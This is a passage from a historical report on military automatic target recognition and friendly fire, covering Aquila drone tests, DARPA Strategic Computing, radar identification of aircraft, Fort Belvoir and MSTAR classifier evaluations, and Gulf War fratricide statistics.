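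When the Army tested the Aquila drone in Texas between November 1986 and March 1987, operators on the ground searched for targets by eye in pictures from its television camera. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) gives the results, counting any group of three or more armoured vehicles as one "array".

| Type of array | Presented | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 428 | 97 | 22.7% |
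| Stationary | 1,139 | 140 | 12.3% |
| All | 1,567 | 237 | 15.1% |

The Army had asked for detection of at least 30 percent of the stationary arrays. Operators found 22 percent of individual stationary targets in the open, 11 percent of those camouflaged with vegetation and 10 percent of those under camouflage netting. Test officials compared the search to looking at the landscape through a soda straw. They thought operators would have found more targets if they had searched more methodically. The drone's jam-resistant radio link also degraded the picture.

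Only 7 of the 105 flights met every requirement, although delayed launches caused many of the failures. GAO recommended that the Army postpone production. People missed about 85 percent of the arrays, which shows why the Army wanted software to help with the search. But the software of the time would not necessarily have done better, because it would have worked from the same poor pictures, and Bhanu reported that existing systems raised many false alarms.

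### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was much broader than LANTIRN or Aquila. It cost more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). Its planners hoped that developing faster computers and better software together would lead to machine intelligence with many military uses.

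Politics had considerable influence on the choice of uses. A history published by the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, describes a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn wanted to advance computing in general and let applications follow. Cooper believed that Congress would pay only for something it could picture, so DARPA built its proposal around an assistant for fighter pilots, a system for managing naval battles and a self-driving land vehicle.

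The machine vision research was mainly for the land vehicle, which DARPA imagined crossing a minefield on reconnaissance. The vehicle had to recognise ground it could drive on, which is a different problem from telling one tank from another. Another planned use, interpreting photographs, was closer to target recognition. Salisbury writes that the vision research made progress on specific tasks, but its algorithms could not interpret images as quickly or accurately as people. A system developed for one setting also tended to fail in others.

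The pilot's assistant would have combined five programs, one of which assessed the situation around the aircraft. In a simulation in March 1988, the assistant dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on evading an attack. It took 180 minutes to do calculations that a real flight would have required in 30. It never entered service. Salisbury's account of what DARPA wanted from Strategic Computing does not mention friendly fire.

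### Missiles and fighters in the same sky

In air defence, by contrast, friendly fire had been a reason to develop identification technology since before the Second World War. Radar could detect an aircraft at night, through cloud and at long range, but the echo did not show which side the aircraft belonged to. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the study by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes a British attempt to solve this in 1937. Engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a test aircraft and used a rotating cam to switch the wire's effective length back and forth, so that the aircraft's echo grew and shrank in a pattern the radar operator could recognise as friendly. This worked for one aircraft at a time, but the patterns of several flying together would have been too jumbled to read.

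Later systems solved that problem with coded queries and replies, but they still could not show that an aircraft that did not reply was an enemy. Not many US allies used the American Mark XII system, so a silent aircraft over Europe might well have been allied.

Commanders dealt with this uncertainty by keeping missiles and fighters apart. They banned friendly aircraft from missile engagement zones, usually strips of airspace, so that missile crews could treat anything that entered as hostile. In the fighter engagement zones outside these strips, missile crews did not routinely fire at aircraft. Friendly pilots crossed the missile zones through undefended corridors. Commanders had to move the corridors often because an enemy who watched the pilots could soon work out the routes. A pilot who had not heard about the latest change might fly into a zone where crews would shoot at any aircraft.

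The Patriot missile, which the US Army introduced in the 1980s, made this division hard to maintain. Its range was so long that, in Europe, Patriot and fighters could both have reached almost all of the airspace. The Army could have limited the distance at which crews fired, but it had bought such an expensive missile largely for its range. The Army and the Air Force therefore began a programme to test joint engagement zones, in which missiles and fighters would operate together. By 1993 the Navy had joined, partly to test a shipboard radar system for identifying aircraft without their cooperation.

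A joint zone is safe only if someone can identify each aircraft before a missile crew fires. The Air Force, which usually set the rules for Patriot in joint operations, wanted positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Patriot batteries could not obtain this evidence themselves and had to wait for higher headquarters to send it. In a large battle, the messages could overload the data network and arrive late. During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders forbade Patriot crews to fire at aircraft. No ground-launched missile hit a friendly aircraft, even though many friendly pilots strayed into Army air defence areas. But Patriot contributed almost nothing to defence against enemy aircraft.

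Fear of friendly fire therefore limited how forces could use one of their most expensive weapons. *Avoiding Fratricide* calls this fear the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. Two radar methods seemed likely to help by identifying aircraft too far away to see.

### Jet engine modulation

Jet engine modulation identifies an aircraft's engine from the way its spinning blades shift the frequency of radar waves. The air intake reflects the waves strongly, so a sophisticated radar can readily detect the shift. It is an example of the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. For an object approaching at *v* metres per second, the shift is

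shift = 2 × v × f / c

where *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. A radar operating at 10 gigahertz and an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second produce a shift of about 16,700 hertz in the echo from the aircraft's body.

The blades add weaker signals on either side of this main echo. If a row of 30 blades turns 200 times a second, 6,000 blades pass any given point each second, and the extra signals appear at intervals of 6,000 hertz. If the pilot throttles back and the row slows to 150 turns a second, the interval falls to 4,500 hertz. This seems to be a problem, because a different engine could produce the same interval at another speed.

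A radar can get around the problem if it picks up two rows of blades on the same shaft. If the second row has 40 blades, the two intervals are 6,000 and 8,000 hertz at the higher speed, and 4,500 and 6,000 at the lower. The ratio is 3 to 4 in both cases. The system can check this ratio and other details of the signal against a library of known engines.

The method should at least separate fighters from transport aircraft. Fighter engines have small, fast fans, while transports have much larger and slower ones. Telling specific types apart is harder, because very different aircraft may share an engine and aircraft of the same type may have different engines. Some American F-16s had a General Electric engine, while others had a modified version of the Pratt & Whitney engine from the F-15. A library would need at least two entries for the F-16, one of which might also match an F-15.

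Jet engine modulation also depends on the angle between the radar and the aircraft, because the radar waves have to reach the engine blades and return. When an aircraft turns side-on, its body hides the blades. In a fight between manoeuvring aircraft, the signature may therefore be missing when a pilot needs it.

### High-resolution radar

The other method measures the structure of the aircraft itself. An ordinary radar sends pulses lasting about a microsecond, in which time a radio wave travels 300 metres. The echoes from the nose and tail of a fighter overlap almost completely, and the aircraft appears as a single blob. Since the wave has to travel out and back, the smallest distance along the beam at which a radar can separate two points is

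distance = c × t / 2

where *t* is the length of the pulse. For a pulse of one microsecond, this is 150 metres. For one of five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), it is 0.75 metres, so a fighter 15 metres long covers about 20 separate steps. The nose, the engine intakes, the wings and the tail each reflect the pulse at a slightly different moment. The radar records the strength of the echo at each step, and a computer compares this profile with a catalogue of known aircraft.

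Radars for identifying ships already used a form of this method. In the 1981 proceedings, V. M. Farmer of the British company EMI described Searchwater, a radar that the Royal Air Force had flown on Nimrod patrol aircraft since 1979. It displayed a detailed profile of a ship, which let the crew classify the ship without flying close enough to see it. A warship may be well over 100 metres long, so a useful profile of one needs much less resolution than a profile of a fighter.

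Farmer's reasons were mostly about keeping the patrol aircraft alive. Its crew had to classify ships from beyond the range of the ships' anti-aircraft missiles, and choose targets for any missiles the aircraft carried. But he also wrote that a ship's failure to answer a friend-or-foe query did not show that it was hostile. The radar was partly a way to find out whether it was, although a person still judged the result.

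High-resolution radar for identifying aircraft was still in research and development in 1993. An aircraft's profile from the side looks nothing like its profile from the front, so the catalogue must include every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle. Even then, some aircraft look alike from certain directions. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* cites a trade journal's description of the Soviet Su-27 as resembling the American F-14 from directly in front or behind.

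The catalogue and the matching software also have to stay secret. The software focuses on a few defining features of each aircraft, and an enemy who knew those features could hide or alter them. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concluded that the United States could not share the algorithms with all its allies. This limits how well the technology can prevent friendly fire, because allies without it could still shoot at American aircraft.

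The armed services agreed that no single measurement would prove that an aircraft was hostile. They expected to combine radar methods with other evidence, such as the aircraft's radio and radar transmissions or where it had taken off. A surveillance aircraft could sometimes follow an enemy fighter from takeoff, but could lose it behind mountains or confuse it with a friendly aircraft that came close.

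### Friendly fire in Army writing before 1991

There is little sign of a similar effort for ground combat. A brief search of published Army and congressional documents from the 1980s found none that gave friendly fire as a reason for developing ground target recognition. Classified documents may have given that reason, since the armed forces kept much of the work on target recognition secret.

The Army knew about the problem. In December 1982 its staff college published *Amicicide*, a historical study by Lieutenant Colonel Charles Shrader. Shrader (1982) called friendly fire a "hitherto little explored" problem and hoped that his examples would interest officers responsible for developing and training combat forces. He found only two earlier books on the subject as a whole. One was a French general's attack on his own high command after the First World War, and the other was about an American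 family whose son had died in Vietnam.

Shrader suggested that friendly fire caused perhaps less than 2 percent of casualties, but warned that the records were very poor. Larsen, an Army major, writes in his 1994 monograph *Fratricide* that this remained the accepted figure until 1991. He adds that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the low figure may partly explain why the armed forces had developed so few devices to prevent friendly fire.

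Larsen also searched an index of military periodicals kept by the Air University Library for articles about fratricide. He found none from 1959 to 1990 and 34 from 1991 to August 1994. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because some earlier articles may have used other terms. Shrader, for example, avoided the word "fratricide" because it already had a technical meaning in artillery. An article on identification equipment could also have been indexed under a different heading. But the Army's main operations manual changed in the same way. By Larsen's account, the 1986 edition did not mention preventing fratricide, while the 1993 edition defined it and treated avoiding it as part of protecting the force.

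Aircraft had carried query-and-reply systems since the Second World War, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that engineers were only then developing them for land vehicles. Most of the military analysts it interviewed agreed that efforts to prevent friendly fire, especially in land combat, had received too little attention.

The stated aims of target recognition in ground combat were to attack faster, offset the enemy's numbers and keep people out of danger. The usual account, that engineers began this work to reduce friendly fire, is therefore mostly wrong for ground combat. The software could also have reduced friendly fire deaths, but only if it could reliably tell one side's tanks from the other's. If it could recognise a tank but not which side it belonged to, using it in a weapon with no person to check the target might well have increased those deaths.

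The account is much closer to the truth for air defence, where the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft was a central reason to identify aircraft at long range. Better identification was also meant to let missile crews use the full range of their weapons.

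## 1984 to 2011: what government tests of target recognition found

### A model battlefield at Fort Belvoir

The US Army tested recognition systems at its night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The Army evaluated more than 75 systems between the early 1980s and 1997, according to Ratches and colleagues. Some developers restricted what the Army could publish about their products, and much of the data went into classified reports, so the public results mostly describe groups of systems.

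The laboratory had a model landscape built at a scale of 1 to 400, on which a seven-metre tank is less than two centimetres long. A television camera filmed it. To imitate a thermal image, the staff painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand to show how warm each would look, then reversed black and white in the picture. Testers could show exactly the same scene to new software years later, which would be impossible outdoors. They also hid a set of images from the developers, who therefore could not adjust their software to fit the test.

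Ratches and colleagues intended the model for comparing systems and warned against treating its results as a measure of absolute performance. In several experiments, a system did equally well on real thermal images and on matching images from the model. However, Ratches reported in 2011 that simulated images could produce realistic detection rates but false-alarm rates very different from those on real images, probably because the simulated backgrounds contained different objects that looked like targets. The false-alarm figures from Fort Belvoir may therefore be a poorer guide to performance in the field than the detection figures.

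The first systems did badly. The statistical classifiers of the early 1980s detected at most 70 percent of targets in low clutter. In 1984 and 1986 the laboratory tested only against backgrounds without clutter, because the systems raised so many false alarms. Even then, the software did little better than the one-in-three accuracy of guessing at distinguishing M60 tanks, M113 armoured personnel carriers and M35 trucks.

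From 1988 the laboratory tested template matching, and by 1992 it was also testing early systems that compared the image with computer models of each vehicle. Detection rose to about 80 percent in low to medium clutter. Recognition improved more, but the false-alarm rate was still high.

Eight of the systems had trouble with faint targets, although they used quite different methods. Testers measured the difference in brightness between a target and its background and divided it by the sensor's random noise. When this ratio fell below about five, the better systems suddenly began to miss targets. Others still detected faint targets, but only because their developers had set a looser threshold, which caused many false alarms. Ratches and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why detection dropped at about five.

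### Machines against people

Clare Walters, who ran many of the Fort Belvoir tests, gave the same images to people and to a range of recognition systems. The clutter in the images was fairly mild. The people had to name every vehicle they found and could not answer "don't know".

| Measure | Machines: mean | Machines: range | People: mean | People: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets detected | 0.688 | 0.604–0.869 | 0.683 | 0.520–0.833 |
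| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 | 3.5–13.3 | 0.23 | 0.02–0.90 |
| Correct choice among three types | 0.705 | 0.541–0.732 | 0.663 | 0.343–0.798 |
| Correct choice among eight types | 0.289 | 0.268–0.353 | 0.586 | 0.298–0.814 |

Machines and people found the same share of the targets, but the machines raised about 35 times as many false alarms. Even the best machine raised nearly four times as many as the worst person. The people were better at telling targets from clutter, not just more cautious, because caution alone would also have made them miss more targets. If a tank commander searched a strip of 300 square degrees and these rates held, a machine would mark about 2,500 false targets and a person about 70.

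With three vehicle types to choose from, the machines did slightly better than the people. With eight, the machines were right only 29 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and the best machine scored far below the average person. The scores for both machines and people count only vehicles that had already been detected. Multiplying these scores by the detection rates suggests that machines found and correctly named about 20 percent of all the targets and people about 40 percent, neither of which would be good enough for deciding whether to fire.

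The confusion matrix shows which mistakes they made. These are the percentages for two of the eight vehicles, the M60 tank and the M163, an anti-aircraft gun mounted on an M113 hull. The other labels include the M1 tank, the M2 Bradley, the M998 Humvee and the M730 missile carrier.

| True vehicle | Labelled by | M60 | M113 | M35 | M1 | M2 | M998 | M163 | M730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
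| M60 | Machines | 17 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| M60 | People | 77 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| M163 | Machines | 10 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 27 | 12 |
| M163 | People | 2 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 4 | 44 | 2 |

The machines labelled the M60 correctly 17 percent of the time and mistook it for the M163 anti-aircraft gun slightly more often. People labelled the M60 correctly 77 percent of the time and sometimes mistook it for the other tank, the M1. People had the most trouble with the M163, which they often mistook for a Bradley, another vehicle with a turret on a boxy tracked hull. The machines never made that mistake, but they labelled the M163 a Humvee, a wheeled vehicle, almost a quarter of the time.

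Ratches and colleagues thought that people and machines might be using different features. If so, a person who carefully checked a machine's labels could catch many of its errors. The size of the human advantage is a little uncertain, because the paper does not explain why people's scores average 71 percent for the eight vehicles in the full matrix but are 59 percent in the overall results.

All eight vehicles were American, so the test could not measure how often a system would mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Ratches and colleagues wrote that friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War had shown the need for reliable identification, but their published comparison measured only whether a system could tell one American vehicle from another.

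### Why scores fell in new conditions

The early systems did much worse with targets or surroundings that were missing from their training images. Ratches and colleagues blamed the choice of features. Engineers had picked measurements that seemed likely to separate targets from backgrounds, without studying how heat, weather and the sensor produce the image.

In a thermal image, a tank can be hotter or colder than its background, as The Lincoln Laboratory Journal pointed out in 1993. The contrast depends on the time of day, the season, recent sunshine and whether the engine has been running. A classifier trained on tanks that had just driven into position might learn to rely on a hot engine and fail to recognize a tank that had been parked overnight.

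Engineers also had no theory for predicting how a system would perform in conditions they had not tested, so they could only find out by trying it. In *Automatic Target Recognition Using HNeT*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, English (2001) concluded that all evidence of success in the field was therefore "entirely anecdotal". He thought this ruled out autonomous use, but not software that helped an image analyst, who could learn its weaknesses by experience.

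Clutter was especially hard to deal with because nobody could measure it. Trained observers at Fort Belvoir graded each scene by eye as low, medium or high clutter. By these grades, clutter reduced the highest detection rate of a template-matching system by up to 40 percent. In high clutter, the system did worse at the finest resolutions as well as at the coarsest, because the extra detail made it harder to tell where the target ended and a neighbouring object began.

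Some researchers tried to calculate clutter from the picture alone, for example by comparing the target's contrast with the variation in the background. This had limited success, because clutter depends on what the system is looking for. Ratches and colleagues gave the example of an American desert seen through a thermal camera. The scene has high clutter for a system searching for people, because a cactus looks much like a standing man, but very little for one searching for vehicles. Without an agreed measure, a buyer could not tell whether a score achieved in one scene with "medium" clutter would apply to another.

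### Combining sensors

A second sensor can remove many false alarms if it responds to a different property of the object. A sun-warmed rock may look like a tank to a thermal camera but return a different radar echo. A sensor that measures distance is particularly useful, because the software can then calculate an object's real size and reject anything too large or too small to be a target.

The Army tested software that combined features from different sensors before deciding what an object was. An aircraft carried the sensors, which were a thermal camera, a laser radar and a millimetre-wave radar, which uses radio waves a few millimetres long. In a desert, adding either radar to the thermal camera reduced false alarms almost tenfold and also improved detection and recognition. In a second test, over farmland and woods, combining the thermal camera with the millimetre-wave radar again reduced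 false alarms considerably, with smaller gains in detection and recognition.

The improvement was larger than Ratches and colleagues had expected, but they warned that the tests did not mean false alarms had been eliminated. As a rough comparison, a tenfold cut in the average machine's rate from the earlier experiment would leave about 0.8 false alarms per square degree, still more than three times the human average. Ratches noted in 2011 that laser radar, one of the extra sensors, needs a lot of power, has a limited range and is unsuitable for searching a wide area.

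### High scores on a public set of radar images

Most researchers outside government could not check results like these because they had no access to the images. This changed in the late 1990s, when the US government released part of a DARPA-sponsored collection called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture and works at night and through cloud.

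The public set contained about 20,000 images of ten types of vehicle, mostly of Soviet design. The images showed each vehicle from every direction, at intervals of about one degree. In the standard test, researchers trained a classifier on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and tested it on images taken at 15 degrees.

Scores on this test were very high. English found that HNeT, a commercial classifier related to neural networks, correctly labelled all but nine of 5,392 test images, or 99.83 percent. But the training and test images showed the same individual vehicles from almost the same height. The experimenters had also used the vehicles' recorded headings, which a system in battle would not have, to turn all the images to a common direction. Without this help, HNeT made 91 errors but was still 98.3 percent accurate, so most of its success came from the close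 match between the two sets of images.

English compared HNeT with the MSTAR programme's own baseline classifier on a harder test, which used three types of vehicle and included individual vehicles absent from the training data. The set had three T-72 tanks, identified by serial number, and the classifiers trained on only one of them. The classifiers could also label an image "other".

| T-72 tested | Images | Correct: MSTAR baseline | Correct: HNeT |
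|---|---|---|---|
| No. 132 (used in training) | 196 | 188 (96%) | 194 (99%) |
| No. 812 | 195 | 112 (57%) | 122 (63%) |
| No. s7 | 191 | 131 (69%) | 138 (72%) |

The overall accuracies for this test were 89 percent for the baseline and 95 percent for HNeT. These figures leave out every image that the classifier labelled "other" and include the vehicles used in training, so they show little of the problem. The baseline classifier labelled tank 812 as an armoured personnel carrier in 35 images.

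Such differences between vehicles are normal in any army. One tank may carry fuel drums on the back, and another may have lost its side skirts. Worrell, Parker and Bryant (1997), in *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness*, warned that systems in service would inevitably encounter versions of a vehicle they had not been trained on. For some types, radar images differed greatly between versions.

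Changes in viewing direction caused even larger losses. In another experiment that English reviewed, HNeT trained only on vehicles facing within a 10-degree range. It made no errors on vehicles turned 5 degrees away from that range, but its accuracy fell to 69.2 percent at 45 degrees. That figure probably overstates its reliability, because about half the images in these tests were of the T-72, on which HNeT made no errors at 45 degrees. If that proportion held in this experiment, HNeT labelled fewer than four in ten of the other vehicles correctly.

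A classifier also has to handle vehicles that are not in its library, which in battle might belong to an ally. In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models* (2001), Bhanu and Jones took a system built to recognise four Soviet vehicles and tested it on a fifth, the BRDM-2 scout car. The system should have labelled every image "unknown", but it misidentified the scout car as one of the four in 68 of 246 images.

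Bhanu and Jones also wanted to test partly hidden vehicles, but no radar images of such vehicles were public. They simulated concealment by deleting some of the bright points that make up a vehicle's radar image, starting from one side. A real bank of earth or a camouflage net would change the image in a much more complex way. The public tests therefore provide little evidence of how well radar classifiers could recognise vehicles whose crews were trying to hide them.

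The images had a more basic flaw, like the one in the story of the network that learned the weather. The background behind each vehicle was so similar in the training and test images that a classifier could often label the vehicle correctly even after it had been removed from the picture. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, listed this among the set's main weaknesses. Unlike the developers whose systems went to Fort Belvoir, researchers also had the test images from the start and could keep adjusting a classifier until it did well on them. MSTAR was still the standard test for this kind of radar in 2020.

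### American and Soviet vehicles in one test

Researchers could not use the public images to measure how often a classifier would mistake an American vehicle for an enemy one. But the MSTAR programme had also taken radar images of American vehicles, and Lincoln Laboratory used both kinds in a test for SAIP, a system meant to help analysts keep up with the images from reconnaissance drones. Seven analysts and a supervisor normally needed about thirty minutes to report on the targets in an area. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could do it in five.

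*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a classifier built with templates of ten American and Soviet vehicles and tested on eight others. Six of the eight were American M2 Bradleys, Soviet BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and T-72s, all types already in the template library. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were not in the library, so the correct answer for them was "unknown".

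The team repeated the test at three resolutions (the size of the smallest detail the radar could separate). Adding up the entries in their confusion matrices shows how often the classifier mistook one side for the other.

| Resolution | Correct overall | Bradleys given a Soviet label | Humvees given a Soviet label | Soviet vehicles given an American label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 0 of 510 | 18 of 244 | 2 of 1,017 |
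| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 8 of 511 | 39 of 244 | 38 of 1,017 |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 89 of 511 | 59 of 244 | 315 of 1,017 |

At the finest resolution, the classifier never gave a Bradley a Soviet label. It also correctly labelled 85 percent of the images of one unfamiliar T-72 and 98 percent of the images of another, so the losses in English's comparison were not inevitable. But it gave the Humvee a Soviet label about 7 percent of the time, even at this resolution, because its library had no Humvee to match.

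At a resolution of one metre, the classifier labelled about one in six Bradley images and one in four Humvee images as Soviet. It also labelled almost a third of the images of Soviet vehicles as American. The Global Hawk drone would survey large areas at this resolution, although analysts could ask for a sharper image of anything suspicious. Sharpening the coarse images by computer raised overall accuracy from 45.4 to 73.4 percent.

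The mistakes were therefore most common in the kind of image that would cover the most ground. Because SAIP showed its results to analysts, a wrong label would not by itself have led to an attack. All the vehicles stood in the open at a single site in Alabama, and the radar imaged them from nearly the same height in training and testing, so the error rates would probably have been higher in a war.

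### The verdict in 2011

Ratches reviewed the field again in 2011, shortly after he retired as chief scientist of the Army's night-vision laboratory. He wrote that the reliability of automatic target recognition in military use was "generally not acceptable for all but a few situations". Systems were useful in low clutter but still produced too many false alarms in medium or high clutter, and they were much less reliable at recognition and identification than at detection. There was still no dependable way to measure clutter.

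He admitted that his verdict was difficult to support without citing classified reports, so outsiders cannot fully check it. But he had seen far more of the evidence than they had, and his verdict agrees with the published tests. It applies most strongly to ground forces looking for targets on the ground. Systems on aircraft did somewhat better, because objects on the ground are harder to mistake for vehicles from above, and the aircraft's known height makes distance easier to estimate.

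Secrecy had also slowed progress. University researchers often could not obtain military images, especially if they had foreign students, so some had developed their software using images of civilian cars on American highways. The Army had recently released more than 300 gigabytes of unclassified images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people, but Ratches considered this only a first step.

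By then, soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan often needed to know whether a person intended to attack them, which is harder to determine than whether a vehicle is a tank. The systems that worked best there simply compared new images of a place with older ones and marked whatever had moved or changed. An analyst then had to find out what it was.

The Army kept working on recognition software because tests had shown that a person using it could find targets in about a tenth of the time it took a person alone. Ratches thought that fully automatic recognition might never be achieved. He expected aided recognition to mature sooner because the operator could make the hardest decisions.

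## 1991 to 1993: the Gulf War makes friendly fire an explicit goal

### The deaths and how investigators found them

In January 1991 the United States and its allies went to war to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. They won quickly, and only 148 Americans died in combat. But American weapons killed 35 of them, or 24 percent, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. They also caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal American casualties, or 15 percent. Nine British soldiers died when American A-10 attack aircraft fired Maverick missiles at their armoured vehicles. The deaths caused political controversy in Britain.

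The Pentagon first counted 11 American deaths from friendly fire, in six incidents. In August 1991, it raised the count to 35 deaths in 28 incidents after investigators searched for the chemical traces that American munitions leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*. American tanks had fired shells of depleted uranium, a very dense metal that leaves a detectable trace on whatever it hits. Investigators in earlier wars seldom had such clear evidence, so part of the apparent increase in friendly fire came from better detection.

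Ground fire caused 24 of the 35 deaths and air attacks caused 11, according to totals compiled from the Pentagon's list of incidents. Most of the dead were in vehicles. Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* (1994), calculated that friendly fire caused 77 percent of American combat vehicle losses. Tank crews in the Gulf were shooting at vehicles they could see, whereas in the Second World War the deadliest incidents came from bombers, and most of those between ground forces came from artillery crews who could not see their targets.

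The Gulf War made preventing friendly fire an explicit aim for ground combat. The House Armed Services Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study the available technology, and the office published its report in 1993. The Army began sending stray friendly vehicles into its training exercises so that soldiers could practise holding their fire. Until then, almost all computer models of combat had left out friendly fire, so planners could not have used them to estimate how many lives a better sight or a recognition system would save.

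### Weapons that outranged identification

American armoured divisions regularly found targets at 3,000 metres and hit them with the first shot at 2,500 metres. Steinweg notes that these ranges were often too great for crews to identify targets consistently. By the line-pair rule of thumb, a sight that gives an even chance of recognising a target as a tank at 3,000 metres gives the same chance of identifying the model only at 1,500 metres. A crew could therefore recognise a tank and destroy it without knowing whose it was.

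Most of the ground incidents happened in darkness, rain, smoke or dust, which made identification harder still. Cruz (1996), in *Fratricide in Air-Land Operations*, wrote that soldiers still identified ground vehicles mainly by eye, and that the range at which they could do so was "completely inadequate at night". Pilots, too, had to launch the Maverick missile before they were close enough to recognise the target. Hillman (1993) also blamed the range of weapons, which had grown faster than the ability to identify friendly forces.

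Crews had little time to look again. The Army trained them to fire within ten seconds of first detecting a target, and good crews needed only six. The first hit usually destroyed the vehicle, so nobody could correct a mistake.

Shorter ranges would not have removed the problem. In exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California, mistaken attacks became less common as the distance shrank, but were very common again at the shortest distances, where the two sides' vehicles were mixed together and crews felt in immediate danger.

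When crews could not identify a vehicle by sight, they relied on where they believed other units were. One night, two American columns were advancing side by side with a low rise between them. Iraqi infantry between the columns fired rocket-propelled grenades at the infantry fighting vehicles in one column. Tank crews in the other column saw the explosions, took them for the gun flashes of Iraqi tanks, and fired back, hitting some of the American vehicles.

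In another case, a gunner recognised friendly vehicles through his thermal sight. A group of American tanks was waiting for a second unit, which had wrongly confirmed by radio that all its vehicles were behind the tanks. Two Iraqi T-55 tanks crossed in front, and the Americans destroyed them. Minutes later, two of the second unit's scout vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction as the T-55s. The gunner noticed that their wheels were hot, which is typical of American infantry fighting vehicles in a thermal image, and called out to hold fire.

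In the second case, recognition software that reliably detected hot wheels could have warned a less alert gunner. In the first case, the tank crews were reacting to flashes in the dark, and software could have helped only if their sights showed the vehicles clearly and they waited for its result.

### The revision of the 2 percent estimate

The Gulf figures caused alarm partly because they far exceeded the accepted rate of about 2 percent of casualties, but the evidence for that rate was weak. Shrader had offered it as a rough estimate, and a 1990 book on battle losses repeated it without citing a source. Some writers also relied on a French general's figure of 2.2 percent for artillery in the First World War. Steinweg notes that the general had taken the figure from a medical study of the war's opening phase and thought it far too low.

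Casualty forms had no category for friendly fire, so the Office of Technology Assessment could not determine how common it was from ordinary military records. The office relied instead on a few surveys in which medical teams had recorded the cause of each casualty in detail.

| Survey | Casualties | Share caused by friendly fire | Share of deaths caused by friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% | 13% |
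| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% | 15% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% | 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 17% | 24% |

The first survey was by James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon who recorded how every casualty in his unit happened. The figures for both Second World War surveys use the Army's narrow definition, which leaves out accidents with weapons, but the Gulf figures include some accidents.

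The Vietnam figure is less direct. Researchers identified the weapon that caused each wound, and the 11 percent comes from four types that almost certainly belonged to American or allied troops, including the M16 rifle. The enemy had captured some M16s, which would make the figure too high. Steinweg examined the records of eleven deaths from M16 bullets and found four attributed to friendly fire, one attributed to an enemy sniper, and six with no shooter identified. The figure may also be too low, because it omits every other type of American weapon.

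The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from these surveys that 2 percent was unrealistic and that 15 to 20 percent might be normal. Steinweg put the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent. The surveys cannot establish an average for all wars, because they cover only a few units and the two from the Second World War come from jungle fighting, where troops often did not know exactly where they were. But each survey found a rate at least five times the customary 2 percent.

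The Gulf percentage was also high because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. In absolute numbers, friendly fire was no worse than in earlier wars. Some officers preferred to compare the 35 deaths with the number of enemy soldiers killed, perhaps 20,000 or more, which gives a rate below 0.2 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison made sense in a war for national survival, where the outcome depends partly on which side loses soldiers faster. In the Gulf, the United States was almost sure to win and wanted to keep its own losses low, so the share of American deaths was a better guide to what needed fixing.

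### How many incidents better recognition could prevent

The Army could study friendly fire in mock battles at the National Training Center, where visiting units fought a resident opposing force. Guns carried lasers, vehicles carried detectors, and computers recorded who had shot whom. A RAND study cited by the Office of Technology Assessment examined 83 of these battles and found 18 cases in which direct fire had hit a friendly vehicle.

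In nine of the 18 cases, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring unit was. In another six, he needed to know the position of a single isolated vehicle. In the remaining three, the friendly vehicle was so close to the enemy that only an identification device could have distinguished it.

Estimates of how common friendly fire was in the exercises varied widely. In the RAND data, at least 1 percent of the visiting units' vehicle losses came from their own direct fire. Steinweg, using records from 1986 to 1990, reported that an average of 11 percent of shots went towards friendly forces, ranging from 5.6 percent in one kind of defence to 25.4 percent in deliberate attacks. The two figures measure different things, losses and shots, and a shot can miss. The very skilled opposing force also destroyed many of the visitors' vehicles, which reduced the share of losses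 caused by friendly fire.

The Army attributed only 26 percent of 58 direct-fire incidents from earlier wars to misidentification, which also suggests that failed recognition was usually not the main cause. If each incident had only the cause listed, a perfect recogniser would have prevented about 15 of the 58.

Investigations of individual Gulf incidents found similar problems. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) attributed an incident on 27 February 1991 to incomplete and confusing orders, a breakdown in coordination, and commanders who had lost control of their units. Navigation was a more basic weakness. American tanks had no compasses, because a magnetic compass does not work inside a 60-ton steel vehicle.

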